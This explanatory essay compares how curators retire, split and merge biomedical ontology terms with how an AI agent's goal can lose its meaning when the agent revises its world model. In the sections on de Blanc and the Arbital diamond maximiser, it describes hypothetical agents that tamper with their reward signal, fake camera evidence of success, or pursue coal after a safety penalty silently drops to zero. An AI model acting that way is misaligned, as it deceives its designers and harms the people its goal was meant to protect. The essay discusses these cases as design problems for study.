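# What the upkeep of biomedical ontologies teaches about agents whose world models change

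## What do a biomedical ontology and an agent's world model have in common?

A biomedical ontology is a formal vocabulary for some part of biology or medicine. It consists of terms, such as "mitochondrion" or "chronic kidney disease stage 5", and the logical relations between them. Researchers and clinicians record their findings in these terms so that a computer can gather records from different people and places. As knowledge changes, trained editors called curators add, retire, merge and split terms and rewrite their definitions, while records in the older terms stay in use. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that curators of the Gene Ontology, one of the best known of these vocabularies, retired 4,173 terms between November 2022 and July 2025.

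Theorists of artificial intelligence have described a similar difficulty for artificial agents. An agent acts on a world model, its own representation of its surroundings, and its designers may have stated its goal in the concepts of that model. If the agent later replaces the model with a more accurate one, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new concepts.

Researchers who study agents often call the world model an "ontology" too, and *Biomedical Ontologies* (Smith, 2022) traces the common history of the two uses. Seventeenth-century philosophers coined "ontology" for the study of what exists. In 1948 the logician Willard Van Orman Quine narrowed the study to working out what kinds of entities scientists commit themselves to in their theories. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took the idea from Quine and wrote in 1980 that the builders of logic-based systems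 must first "list everything that exists, building an ontology of our world". By 1993 the computer scientist Tom Gruber had defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", and much of computing adopted his definition. Biologists and physicians built their vocabularies with tools from this tradition. Here, "ontology" means the biomedical kind, and "world model" means the agent's.

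### The Gene Ontology and SNOMED CT

The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary for what genes do. Curators of the fruit fly, mouse and yeast databases started it in 1998 because each database used different terms for the same functions. Aleksander and colleagues explain that its terms fall into three groups. Molecular functions are the activities of gene products, which are usually proteins. Cellular components are the parts of the cell where those activities happen, and biological processes are the larger programmes they contribute to, such as the replication of DNA. The July 2025 release held 39,906 terms. By then, curators had used them in 1,135,364 experimentally supported statements drawn from more than 185,000 publications.

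Some biologists use the Gene Ontology to look up a single gene, but it has more influence through a statistical procedure called enrichment analysis. A laboratory might find several hundred genes that are more active in a tumour than in healthy tissue. The analyst then checks which Gene Ontology terms turn up among those genes more often than chance would explain, and treats the result as a clue to the biology. Because the Gene Ontology is the standard tool for this work, a change in its terms can change the conclusions a laboratory draws from the same measurements.

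Doctors, nurses and software vendors use SNOMED CT to code diagnoses, findings and procedures in health records. SNOMED International, which owns it, describes its purpose in *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) as a consistent way of "indexing, storing, retrieving, and aggregating clinical data". Its lineage is older than the Gene Ontology's. The timeline in SNOMED International's *What is an antecedent version of SNOMED CT?* begins in 1965 with SNOP, a nomenclature for pathologists, and dates the first release of SNOMED CT to 2002. Nine countries founded SNOMED International in 2007. According to its *Members* page, it now has 54 members, all government agencies or government-endorsed bodies, and has licensed the vocabulary to more than 50,000 individuals and organisations. In England, the NHS's *SNOMED CT* standard has been in effect since November 2016 and replaces the older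 Read codes. It covers general practice, hospitals, maternity care and mental health, among other settings. Countries can also add their own terms. The National Library of Medicine distributes an American version, and its *US Edition* page lists 286 new American terms in the September 2026 release.

Both vocabularies come out as dated releases, and their owners archive the old ones, so a scientist who publishes an analysis can name the exact version it used.

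### One term and one annotation

According to the Gene Ontology's overview, every term has an identifier, a label, a definition and, except for the three top terms, at least one relation to another term. For example, the identifier GO:0003700 belongs to a term about transcription factors, the proteins that attach to DNA and increase or decrease the copying of genes.

The identifier is GO:0003700. Its digits deliberately carry no meaning, because a code that described the term would go out of date whenever the description did. The label, meant for human readers, is "DNA-binding transcription factor activity". It includes the word "activity" because the term stands for something a protein does, not the protein itself.

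FlyBase, the database of fruit fly genetics, gives the term's current definition in its *CV Term Report* (2026). The term covers any activity that regulates the transcription of sets of genes by binding selectively and non-covalently to a specific double-stranded DNA sequence within a regulatory region. This definition fixes the term's referent, the class of things in the world that the term stands for. It excludes proteins that influence transcription without binding to DNA.

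Relations link the term to other terms. GO:0003700 is a subtype of "transcription regulator activity", and several narrower terms sit below it, including one each for activators, repressors and bacterial sigma factors. The structure is a graph rather than a tree because a term can have several parents. For example, "DNA-binding transcription activator activity, RNA polymerase II-specific" sits below both the term for activators and the term for factors that work with that polymerase.

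Terms also have synonyms, which curators mark as exact, broader, narrower or loosely related. GO:0003700 was once labelled "transcription factor activity", which is now one of its broader synonyms. Sol Genomics Network, a database of plant genomes, shows another label and a different definition in its entry *GO:0003700 'sequence-specific DNA binding transcription factor activity'*. The identifier has therefore had at least three labels. It is harder to tell whether its referent has stayed the same, since a new definition can change what a term covers.

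An annotation is a recorded statement that uses a term. By the rules in Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations*, it must contain at least a gene product, a term, a reference to a source, and a code for the type of evidence. Take the human gene TP53. Its protein, p53, is a transcription factor that can halt cell division, start DNA repair or trigger the death of the cell, as the Human Protein Atlas summarises. One row in the p53 table at Mouse Genome Informatics, a database that also lists the human counterparts of mouse genes, reads as follows:

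| Gene | Term | Evidence | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 (human) | GO:0003700, DNA-binding transcription factor activity | IDA | PubMed 7587074 |

IDA stands for "inferred from direct assay". The row records that the human p53 protein carries out DNA-binding transcription factor activity, based on a direct laboratory test in the publication with that PubMed number. An older table from Mouse Genome Informatics contains the same statement, with the same identifier, evidence code and publication, under the label "transcription factor activity". The curators had renamed the term, and nobody had to rewrite the annotation. Renaming is the easiest kind of revision, and handling it this way requires only that the identifier be separate from the label.

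The row also implies annotations that it doesn't state. An annotation to a term also applies to the term's parents, so p53 counts as having "transcription regulator activity" without a separate entry. Negative annotations, which record that a gene product lacks an activity, apply to the narrower terms instead. A curator who moves a term to a different parent therefore changes what all its annotations imply, including those that nobody has looked at for years. FlyBase lists 294 fruit fly genes with a direct annotation to GO:0003700, and fruit flies are one of thousands of species with GO annotations.

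In medicine the corresponding object is often a stored query, a saved rule that selects records by their identifiers. A kidney clinic might keep one that lists every patient with end-stage renal disease. In June 2026 the curators of SNOMED CT retired that term as outdated and replaced it with "Chronic kidney disease stage 5" (SNOMED International, *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition*, 2026). A query that uses only the old identifier will still run and return patients, but it will miss those whose doctors have recorded the disease under the new one.

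### An agent with a utility function

De Blanc (2011) named the corresponding problem for agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He defines an agent as any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. He assumes that the goal is a utility function, which gives each possible state of the world model a number for how good that state is. If O₀ is the set of states in the agent's first model, the utility function is a mapping U: O₀ → ℝ, from states to real numbers. The agent predicts which states its possible actions would bring about and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

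Suppose the agent then finds that another model, O₁, describes its surroundings better. U assigns numbers only to the states of O₀. De Blanc introduced the term ontological crisis for this situation, in which the agent has changed its model and its original goal "may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology". Until the crisis is resolved, the agent cannot plan, because it cannot rank the outcomes it now predicts.

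His example is an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In the classical model, a state is a list of atoms with their positions and velocities. For a simple gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms, so a programmer could write the goal as U(s) = −|T(s) − 293|, where T(s) is the temperature in kelvins computed from the velocities in state s. Utility rises as the gas gets closer to 293 kelvins, about 20 °C. The agent then learns quantum physics. Its new states are not lists of atoms with definite positions and velocities, and atoms may not be among the basic elements of the model at all, so the new model does not supply the inputs that the formula needs.

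The example is milder than it may look, because physicists made the same revision and kept temperature, which is well defined in quantum statistical mechanics. They could do this because they understood what the classical formula was for. The agent has only the formula, so any instruction for applying it to quantum states has to come from somewhere else, whether from its designers or from a general rule for translating goals. De Blanc proposed such a rule for small models with a finite number of states.

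A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when its world model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, always maximises the signal in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal only stands in for that. An agent with such a goal may also have reason to tamper with the signal. For example, an agent whose goal is a thermometer reading of 20 °C could heat the room or hold a match under the thermometer.

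### The diamond maximiser

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, gives a longer treatment. Arbital is a wiki about AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The article's example is a program that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately odd, because the amount of diamond seems to have a crisp definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The example therefore avoids the difficulty of describing complicated human values, but two problems remain.

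One of them is the unknown substrate. The designers may not know what the world, and therefore diamond, is made of. Suppose they know chemistry but not nuclear physics. They build an agent, which the article calls AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses all describe the universe as an arrangement of classical atoms. Carbon atoms are a basic type of object in this model, type 6. The utility function counts type 6 objects bonded to exactly four other type 6 objects. The agent takes the action with the highest expected count across all its hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

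When this agent meets experimental evidence of nuclei and quantum effects, it has no hypothesis that contains either. The simplest atomic universe that still fits the data is one in which an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then pursue diamonds in the universe that houses the computer. It is unclear what the agent would do in practice, but there is little reason to expect it to produce diamonds.

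Considering more hypotheses would not fix this by itself. Suppose the agent also considers universes made of quarks, and its utility function returns a constant *c* for all of them because it finds no objects of type 6 there. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of P(h)·U(h, a) over all hypotheses h. The quark universes add *c* times their total probability to this sum, which is the same amount for every action, so they don't affect which action the agent prefers. The agent behaves as if it had given those universes zero probability. In the article's metaphor, such an agent cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

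A person in the same position would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and treats the general rule for it as an open problem. Even the commonsense answer leaves some cases undecided. An agent that knows about neutrons can tell carbon-12 from carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds but has two more neutrons. The old concept doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because nobody who used it could have drawn the distinction. A curator would recognise this as a split, in which one term is divided into narrower ones and the old records don't show which of them applies. The article adds that the choice can depend on values as well as facts. It compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where people may agree about every detail of the animal's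 brain and still disagree about how much it matters.

The other problem is the unknown representation. Here the designers know exactly what diamonds are, but not how the agent's model represents them. The original AIXI is the extreme case. Its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its sensor readings. One of those programs may well contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general procedure for reading the number of diamonds out of it. The designers can interpret only the program's predictions about the camera. If they ask for camera images of diamonds, they will get images, which the agent can produce without making any diamonds.

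Of the two, unknown representation is likely to cause trouble sooner, according to Arbital. A realistic agent would not model everything atom by atom. It would use several levels at once, modelling wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering, and it would keep reorganising them as it found more efficient ways to compute. The agent is therefore likely to change how it represents diamonds long before it makes a discovery about what diamonds are.

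A commenter on the article doubts that the example shows a deep problem. The commenter blames the toy set-up, which tempts designers to write "diamond" by hand into a fixed model, and calls that strategy an obvious dead end. In the commenter's view, an agent that learned from experience what people mean by a word could use the same learning to work out what the word refers to under a new physics, and its beliefs about the referent would change along with its other beliefs. The objection has force against AIXI-atomic but less against carbon-14, where learning more physics leaves the question open. The commenter also grants that getting agents to care about things in the world at all is a real problem, and objects mainly to this way of attacking it.

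### The comparison

The parts of an ontology and the parts of an agent can be paired:

| In a biomedical ontology | In an agent | Example of each |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Concept in the world model | "End-stage renal disease"; "carbon atom" |
| Annotation or stored query | Goal, in the form of a utility function | A list of all patients with the disease; "make as much diamond as possible" |
| Release | State of the world model at one time | The edition of June 2026; the model after the discovery of nuclei |
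| Curator | Whoever or whatever revises the agent's concepts | An editor at SNOMED International; the designers, or the agent's own learning |

Curators have kept old records usable through decades of ontology revisions, so similar methods might keep an agent's old goal usable when the agent revises its world model. This is an argument by analogy, which the later sections test. Its strength depends on how similar the two cases are in the respects that matter, and some rows of the table show a closer match than others.

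The second row pairs an annotation, which states a fact, with a goal, which states what to bring about. A stored query is closer to a goal, because it is an instruction that someone wrote in old terms and a machine keeps carrying out in new circumstances. Of the three, only the annotation has a reference, so a curator who doubts how the p53 row fits a revised term can go back to the publication and see what the experimenters measured. A utility function of the kind de Blanc describes holds numbers for states, without a record of why the programmer chose them.

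Of the two halves of the diamond problem in the first row, curators deal with unknown substrate all the time, whenever biologists find out that something they had a term for is really two things, or is something else. Unknown representation hardly troubles them, because an ontology is a published list and anyone can look up GO:0003700. But they do have a related problem, which is working out what a term stands for. Smith complains that the makers of SNOMED CT, who call their terms "concepts", have used that word for a clinical idea, for the code of the idea, and for the class of real things the code refers to. Since "SNOMED CT concept" is the top node of the hierarchy, a literal reader must conclude that a patient with a headache is suffering from a SNOMED CT concept. Doctors don't make that mistake, because they know about headaches independently of the vocabulary. An agent whose utility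 function counts objects of type 6 has no independent knowledge to correct it, unless its designers provide some.

The last row is the loosest comparison. A team of editors revises the Gene Ontology, mostly at the request of scientists who use it, and those scientists can complain when a change spoils their results. The agent in de Blanc's paper revises its own model, and no one is there to object if a change spoils its utility function.

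## What happens to a term when it is retired?

Curators call the retirement of a term obsoletion. The usual rules for it are in *Stability of Term Meaning (principle 19)*, published by the OBO Foundry, which coordinates a large group of open biomedical ontologies, including the Gene Ontology. A term becomes a candidate for retirement when its definition misses what the curators meant it to cover, when research shows that the thing it refers to does not exist, or when people have misused or misunderstood it too often. A curator who wants a term to refer to something else must create a new term, which often leads to the retirement of the old one.

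### The procedure

Retirement begins with a search. OBO Academy's *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term*, a guide for ontology editors, advises the curator to find out which annotations, other ontologies and other terms use the term, and to notify the groups affected. The curator then makes four changes, all of which the OBO Foundry requires:

1. Mark the term as obsolete with a tag that programs can read.
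2. Put the word "obsolete" in front of the label, for people who see only the label.
3. Remove all of the term's logical relations.
4. Remove or replace every use of the term elsewhere in the ontology.

The text definition stays. The curator should also add links to any replacements, and may record a reason.

The third change is necessary because the tag has no logical force. Programs called reasoners use the relations between terms to infer statements that nobody entered, such as that p53 has "transcription regulator activity" because it has a narrower activity. In a 2007 mailing-list discussion of OWL, the standard language for ontologies, Ibach read the specification as meaning that a reasoner should treat a class marked as deprecated like any other. Removing the relations makes the old class "opaque to reasoners", as Bug put it in the same discussion. If curators retired GO:0003700 in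 this way, the p53 annotation would remain on file, but reasoners could infer nothing further from it.

The fourth change takes more thought. Suppose an anatomy ontology records that a finger is part of a hand and a hand is part of an arm. If the curators retire "hand" and name a replacement, the finger becomes part of the replacement. If they have no replacement, they can record directly that the finger is part of the arm, which the reasoner had previously inferred from the other two relations.

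OBO Foundry illustrates the procedure with OBI:0001574, from an ontology of laboratory methods. The term stood for a test of how well a molecule binds to MHC proteins, which display fragments of other proteins to the immune system. In this version of the test, the MHC came from broken-up cells and the laboratory measured binding by radioactivity. The retired record looks like this:

| Part of the record | Content after retirement |
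|---|---|
| Identifier | OBI:0001574, unchanged |
| Label | "obsolete cell lysate MHC competitive binding assay using radioactivity detection" |
| Definition | The old text, with "OBSOLETE." in front |
| Status | is_obsolete: true |
| Reason | IAO:0000227, the code for "terms merged" |
| Exact replacement | OBI:0001544 |
| Relations to other terms | None |

A program can no longer tell from this record that the test was a kind of binding assay, but a person can still read it in the definition. The reason for retiring the term is less dependable than the rest of the record. Curators don't have to give one, and over the years they have used several formats, including free-text comments that a program may not be able to interpret.

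### Why the identifier stays

"A good ontology will never delete an identifier," according to OAK's *Looking up obsoleted entities*, part of the documentation for a software toolkit. The identifier may still be in old databases, publications and stored queries that the curators don't control. If they deleted it, someone who found it in a ten-year-old data file couldn't look up what it had meant.

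Giving the identifier to a new term would be worse, because the old records would still look valid. If GO:0003700 were reassigned to the transport of sugar, the p53 row would record that p53 transports sugar, with a real publication as evidence. The OBO Foundry prevents this by requiring a new identifier for a new meaning. Curators can bring a term back under its old identifier if the meaning is the same. The Gene Ontology's *Restoring an Obsolete Ontology Term* tells them to reverse the steps used to retire the term and add a comment that it has been reinstated.

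Automated checks can detect mistakes in the fourth step. The OBO Foundry's dashboard reports an error if a retired term still has logical relations or if another term's relations refer to it. *Deprecated Class Reference* describes the same check in ROBOT, a widely used editing tool. The error matters because a live term that depends on a retired one has lost part of its meaning. If a term is logically defined as "regulation of X" and X no longer has any relations, a reasoner can't tell what kind of regulation it is or where the term belongs.

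Mondo's *Repair axioms pointing to deprecated classes*, written for editors of a disease ontology, gives two causes of such errors. An editor may retire a term and forget to repair the terms that refer to it. The errors can also appear without any carelessness, when another team retires terms that the ontology imports.

Checking for references to retired terms doesn't make anyone fix them. OBO Foundry's *ROBOT Report* on HAO, an ontology of insect anatomy, lists four such references. Another OBO Foundry report, on a different vocabulary, counts 10,118.

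### Exact and suggested replacements

A retired term can have two kinds of link to other terms. According to Mungall and Ireland in *The OBO Flat File Format Guide, version 1.4*, a "replaced_by" link gives an exact replacement, so a program can safely follow it and reassign records automatically. A "consider" link gives only a suggested replacement, which a human expert must examine before any records are reassigned.

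Cell Ontology's *Keep terms up-to-date* gives examples of a retired term with an exact replacement and one with only suggested replacements. "Osteoprogenitor cell" has one exact replacement, CL:0007010, so a database can switch to it automatically. "Cell by function" has three suggested replacements, "cell", "native cell" and "cell in vitro". Its curators had realised that any cell can be classified by its function, so the term meant no more than "cell". A program still can't choose the replacement, because the best one depends on whether the person who used the term was describing cells in a body, in a dish or in general.

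The Gene Ontology runs a program that applies this distinction to annotations. Its output, *GORULE violations assigned by GOC*, covers records dated 28 April 2026. In 24 cases, including an annotation of the yeast gene PEP1, the program found a retired term with a replacement, repaired the annotation and issued a warning. In 12 other cases, including one for the fruit fly gene Syx4, it found no replacement and reported an error.

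An automatic repair is only as reliable as the link it follows from a retired term to its replacement. Wood (2013), a curator of yeast data, was happy to follow exact replacements automatically in an ontology of yeast phenotypes. But she warned her colleagues to "Never use these automatically for GO", and blamed the way the Gene Ontology tended to retire specific terms. The Gene Ontology's own software now makes such repairs routinely. The same link name can also mean different things in different vocabularies. In SNOMED CT, "REPLACED_BY" marks a replacement that is explicitly not equivalent, according to SNOMED International's *REPLACED_BY*.

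### Retirements in the Gene Ontology, 2022 to 2025

Aleksander and colleagues compare the Gene Ontology of July 2025 with the release of 3 November 2022 (misprinted once in their paper as 2025). Between those dates, curators retired more than five terms for each one they added. The last column below shows the retired terms as a fraction of the November 2022 total implied by the other figures.

| Branch | Terms in July 2025 | Added | Retired | Share retired |
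|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | 10,155 | 359 | 1,483 | 13% |
| Cellular component | 4,052 | 103 | 90 | 2% |
| Biological process | 25,699 | 306 | 2,600 | 9% |
| Total | 39,906 | 768 | 4,173 | 10% |

For many years the ontology grew as curators requested the terms they needed to annotate particular experiments. Over the last five years, its editors have spent more time reviewing whole branches. They have retired terms mainly because the terms duplicated others, complicated the structure, or had few or inconsistent annotations, and seldom because of new discoveries. Users had often complained that enrichment analysis gave them long lists of nearly identical terms.

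Aleksander and colleagues give five common reasons for retirement:

- **The term described the result of disturbing a cell.** One example is "negative regulation of necrotic cell death". If a researcher disables a gene and more cells die, it doesn't follow that the gene's normal role is to prevent those deaths.
- **The term was in the wrong branch.** "Histone H2A acetylation" was listed as a biological process, but it is a single activity that an enzyme carries out.
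- **The term combined several simpler ones.** Curators now express "histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus" by linking separate annotations in a model of the pathway.
- **The term covered only a step or mechanism within a reaction.** The example is one step in the transfer of sulphur from cysteine.
- **The term named an unsuitable substrate.** No known enzyme was specific enough to justify the term, or the reaction didn't matter in living organisms.

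All five concern how to divide up and describe biology, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that learns new physics than a reader might infer from the total of 4,173. They are closer to Arbital's other scenario, in which an agent reorganises its concepts to compute more efficiently.

Curators may have decisions to make even when the reason for retiring a term is simple. They retired the process "DNA methylation on cytosine" because it duplicated a molecular function, the activity of the enzyme that does the methylating. They annotated many of its genes to a more informative process, rather than just moving them to the function. In that process, DNA methylation helps pack part of a chromosome into a dense, inactive form.

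### Why the Gene Ontology stopped merging terms

Gene Ontology curators used to be able to merge a duplicate term into another instead of retiring it. *The Gene Ontology resource* (Carbon, Douglass and colleagues, 2020) reported that over two years they had retired 661 terms and merged 752 others. According to the Gene Ontology's *Merging Ontology Terms*, the curators chose a "winning" term, and the losing term no longer had its own entry. The losing term's identifier became an alternative identifier of the winner, its label usually became a synonym, and its logical definition was deleted.

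The curators stopped merging duplicate terms in 2022. They now retire the duplicate and give it an exact replacement. Aleksander and colleagues don't say why, but the likely reason is that a merge destroys information. OAK describes merging as a more extreme form of retirement with replacement, because the details of the merged term are lost. For example, curators retired "sphingosine hydroxylase activity" because it was equivalent to another term. Its record still contains its name, its definition, the publication behind the definition, the reason for retirement and a link to the replacement. If the two terms later turn out not to be equivalent, a curator can see what the old one meant, whereas a merge might have left only a synonym.

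The change from merging terms to retiring them took a long time. The minutes of the Gene Ontology's *Ontology meeting 2015-05-28* (2015) have an item headed "No more merges", with the instruction to retire terms and use the replacement tag. But the 752 merges came later, and the editors were still discussing the choice in October 2022, when the Gene Ontology's *Ontology meeting 2022-10-24* (2022) recorded one participant's preference for retirement.

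### The histone-binding review

Retiring a term can take a lot of work when it has no exact replacement. One example involves histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. Cells attach small chemical groups to histones, such as methyl and acetyl groups, and these marks affect which genes are active. The Gene Ontology had terms for proteins that bind to marked histones, including "methylated histone binding" and "acetylated histone binding".

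The binding terms were a problem because binding could be part of different activities. Proteins called readers recognise a mark on a histone and bring other proteins to it, erasers bind to a marked histone to remove the mark, and writers add marks. Curators therefore replaced the binding terms with terms for these activities, such as "histone H3K36me3 reader activity" and "histone H3K36 demethylase activity". The ontology now has more than 200 terms for modifying and reading histones.

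An old annotation recorded that a protein bound to a methylated histone, but not what the protein did there, so a program had no basis for choosing between the new terms. Aleksander and colleagues report that curators reviewed more than 2,000 annotations by hand. They could do this because each annotation cites a publication or other source.

### A goal that names a retired concept

An agent's goal can also depend on a concept that its world model no longer contains. Following the curators' example, the agent should then be able to detect that its goal is undefined. Arbital's diamond maximiser can't do this. Its utility function returns a constant for a universe made of quarks, and because a constant has no effect on the agent's choices, the agent carries on. If the function returned "undefined" instead, expected utility would be undefined too, because it is a sum over all the agent's hypotheses.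 The program would then report an error, much as the Gene Ontology's software does for the Syx4 annotation, and the designers would find out that the goal needed attention.

This rule would be too strict. A cautious agent always gives some small probability to hypotheses in which its goal makes no sense, so it could never act. The designers would have to set a limit, such as a total probability of 1%, above which the agent stops. Curators don't need a limit, because a term is either retired or not. They can also leave a faulty annotation alone for months, whereas an agent that runs a hospital's heating has to do something in the meantime, and its designers would have to decide in advance what it does.

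Letting the agent switch to the nearest concept in its new model would avoid the interruption, but the agent might choose the wrong concept, as the histone terms show. Suppose its goal is to find drugs that increase "methylated histone binding", and its model comes to distinguish readers from erasers. Both are close to the old concept, but a drug that helps readers leaves the methyl marks in place, while one that helps erasers removes them. If the designers wanted the marks to have more effect, choosing erasers would defeat their purpose, and the agent's own measure of success might still go up.

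Curators allow automatic substitution only where someone has already judged the replacement to be exact, and the Gene Ontology's software still issues a warning each time. An agent could follow the same policy, switching and logging the change when it has an exact replacement and asking when it has only suggestions. It would sometimes ask needless questions, such as whether a carbon atom with a nucleus is still a carbon atom.

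The Gene Ontology's curators have begun to use an AI agent for some of their editing, and are still evaluating it. SkillsMP's *term-obsoletion*, a copy of instructions for such an agent, has a similar policy. If the agent has a direct replacement that looks reasonable, it can retire the term without studying the consequences in detail. In harder cases it must check the publications behind the annotations to work out whether each annotation is still valid. If the right course is unclear, it should change nothing and post its questions for the curators.

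### When there is no replacement

Sometimes a retired term has no successor because there was never anything for it to refer to. An older Gene Ontology editing guide gives the example of "rubidium ion transport". Laboratories use rubidium as a stand-in for potassium when they measure how ions move into cells. The term described the test, and there was no separate biological process behind it.

An agent's goal can likewise refer to something that turns out not to exist. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston, and that air full of it could not support life. Suppose they had built an agent to keep phlogiston out of the air in a mine. Once the agent learned modern chemistry, it could conclude that the amount of phlogiston is zero in every possible state of the mine. Its goal would then be fully met whatever it did, even if the miners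 were suffocating. If phlogiston were instead recorded as having "no replacement", the agent would report that its goal no longer referred to anything. The designers could go back to the old definition, see that they had been worried about air that people can't breathe, and write a new goal about oxygen.

The designers would answer differently if they had wanted the agent to collect phlogiston for its own sake. Nothing could replace it, so they could only withdraw the goal. If the agent has only a formula that measures phlogiston, it can't tell these two cases apart. It also needs some record of why the designers wanted the formula.

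A goal with several parts is more dangerous. Suppose the mining agent's utility function rewards coal and subtracts a penalty for phlogiston. The discovery that phlogiston doesn't exist sets the penalty to zero. The agent still has a well-defined goal, to dig as much coal as possible, but it has lost the only part that protected the miners. A curator who retires a term has to find everything that uses it and repair each use separately. The designers would likewise have to repair the penalty before the agent went back to work.

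## How are old records carried over when a term is split or merged?

For the people who hold the old records, merging two terms is far easier than splitting one. SNOMED CT used to contain the term "polycystic ovaries". Its curators split the term because a doctor who chose it may have meant polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, or only that the ovaries had a certain appearance on a scan, which healthy women can have too. The numbers that follow are invented.

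Suppose a hospital already had two codes, with 700 records of the syndrome and 300 of the appearance, and the curators merged them. A program could give all 1,000 records the surviving code without anyone opening a patient's notes, because each old code leads to exactly one new code. Every record would still be true but less specific. If the program overwrote the old codes, though, nobody could later tell the 700 records from the 300.

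A split needs that missing inverse. Now the hospital has 1,000 records under the single code "polycystic ovaries". In 700 of them the doctor meant the syndrome and in 300 the appearance, but a program finds the same code 1,000 times. The hospital has several choices, none of them good:

| What the hospital does | Records with a wrong new code | Records that a search for the syndrome finds |
|---|---|---|
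| Gives every record the code for the syndrome | 300 | 1,000 |
| Assigns the codes at random, 70 to 30 | 420 on average | 700 on average |
| Keeps the old code and leaves it out of searches | None | None |
| Keeps the old code and includes it in searches for either meaning | None | 1,000 |

Random assignment gets the total right but is the worst method for individual patients. On average, 210 women with the syndrome lose their diagnosis and 210 without it gain one. The hospital also has to know what proportion of the women have the syndrome, which the codes don't contain. If somebody reads 100 records and finds 70 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%.

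Reading all 1,000 would be better, provided the notes mention hormone tests or prescriptions. If the doctor entered only the code, the information was never recorded and cannot be recovered.

Old records can still answer some questions after a term is split. A researcher who wants every patient with either condition can use all 1,000 records, since the answer doesn't depend on the distinction.

### Mondo's procedure for a split

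Mondo's curators can't sort other people's records, so they give the owners time to do it. Mondo's *SOP Splitting Terms* describes the steps:

1. Reserve identifiers for the new terms.
2. Find out, where possible, whether outside groups use the old term. One such group is ClinGen, which assesses the evidence that links genes to diseases.
3. Tag the old term as a candidate for retirement, name its successors, and send users a report.
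4. Wait for two release cycles.
5. If nobody has objected, add the new terms and retire the old one.

Mondo comes out monthly, so the wait is about two months. Groups that have used the term can ask for up to a year, because they may need that long to review their annotations.

The procedure's example is permanent neonatal diabetes, a rare form of diabetes that begins in early infancy. OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders that Mondo draws on, renamed its entry to "Diabetes mellitus, permanent neonatal 1" and gave the unnumbered name to a wider series that includes it. In such cases Mondo's curators retire the old term and create new identifiers for both successors, even though one of them has the old name. This is consistent with the OBO Foundry's rule that a new meaning needs a new identifier.

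### How SNOMED CT links retired terms to current ones

SNOMED CT has too many users for its curators to wait for each of them. They link the retired term to one or more current terms instead, and the type of link tells software how far to trust it. SNOMED International's *Changes to Components* pairs each type with the reasons for retirement that permit it. The main ones are:

| Link | Reason for retirement | How to read the link |
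|---|---|---|
| SAME AS | Duplicate | The current term has exactly the same meaning |
| REPLACED BY | Erroneous, outdated, against editorial policy, or derived from a classification | The current term is close, and often more general |
| POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO | Ambiguous | One of these terms is what the doctor meant |
| POSSIBLY REPLACED BY | Outdated | One of these terms is the best available, but none is exact |
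| PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO | Derived from a classification | All of these terms together give the old meaning |
| WAS A | Limited | The current term is the old term's former parent |

When duplicate codes are merged, a SAME AS link points from each retired code to the one that was kept. Many duplicates date from the creation of SNOMED CT, which combined an American vocabulary with a British one. SNOMED International's *SAME_AS* describes five codes for an extra ear that entered the new vocabulary in 2002. Curators recognised two of them as duplicates immediately and retired another two in 2008, so four codes now point to the fifth. Curators also create duplicates by accident. In January 2018 they added "Fracture of spine due to birth injury", although "Fracture of spine due to birth trauma" had existed since 2002, and they retired the new code six months later.

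SNOMED International treats a SAME AS link as a permanent judgement that anything true of the current term is true of the retired one, and vice versa. Its *Draft Editorial Guidance* therefore lets software convert records without human review. For a REPLACED BY link, the user should be able to choose a different term.

A split of an ambiguous term requires several POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO links, and the curators must cover every meaning a doctor could have intended. For "polycystic ovaries" they already had a term for the syndrome but had to create one for the appearance. Each old record should fit one of the targets without gaining or losing detail. SNOMED International's *POSSIBLY_EQUIVALENT_TO* gives real links that break this rule. A retired code for anthrax pointed to "Anthrax" and "Inhalational anthrax", so a user who picked "Inhalational anthrax" would add a detail about the lungs that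 nobody had recorded. A retired code for the removal of tear-gland tissue pointed only to kinds of "operation", which lost the fact that the surgeon had removed something.

Curators sometimes create a term only so that old records have something exact to point to. For example, one retired term about swollen breasts could refer to pregnancy, to the weeks after birth, or to breastfeeding at an unspecified time. SNOMED International's *Ambiguous Concept* tells curators to create a separate term for each meaning, then retire the one for the unspecified time because it is unsuitable for new records. That term can still link the old data to a current term.

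PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO can also point to several terms, but software has to add all of them to the patient's record. If curators retired a hypothetical code for "asthma with eczema", a patient with that code would need both current terms. A program that treated POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO this way would give all 1,000 women both diagnoses. However, SNOMED International's guidance also assigns PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO to terms joined by "and/or", even though a patient with such a code may have had only one of the conditions.

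POSSIBLY REPLACED BY is for splits that follow a discovery. Suppose biologists find that one species of bacterium is really two. A doctor who recorded the old species meant the organism as people then understood it, so her record wasn't ambiguous. Neither new term expresses what she meant, though one of them correctly describes what her patient had. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 raise the same difficulty for Arbital's diamond maximiser.

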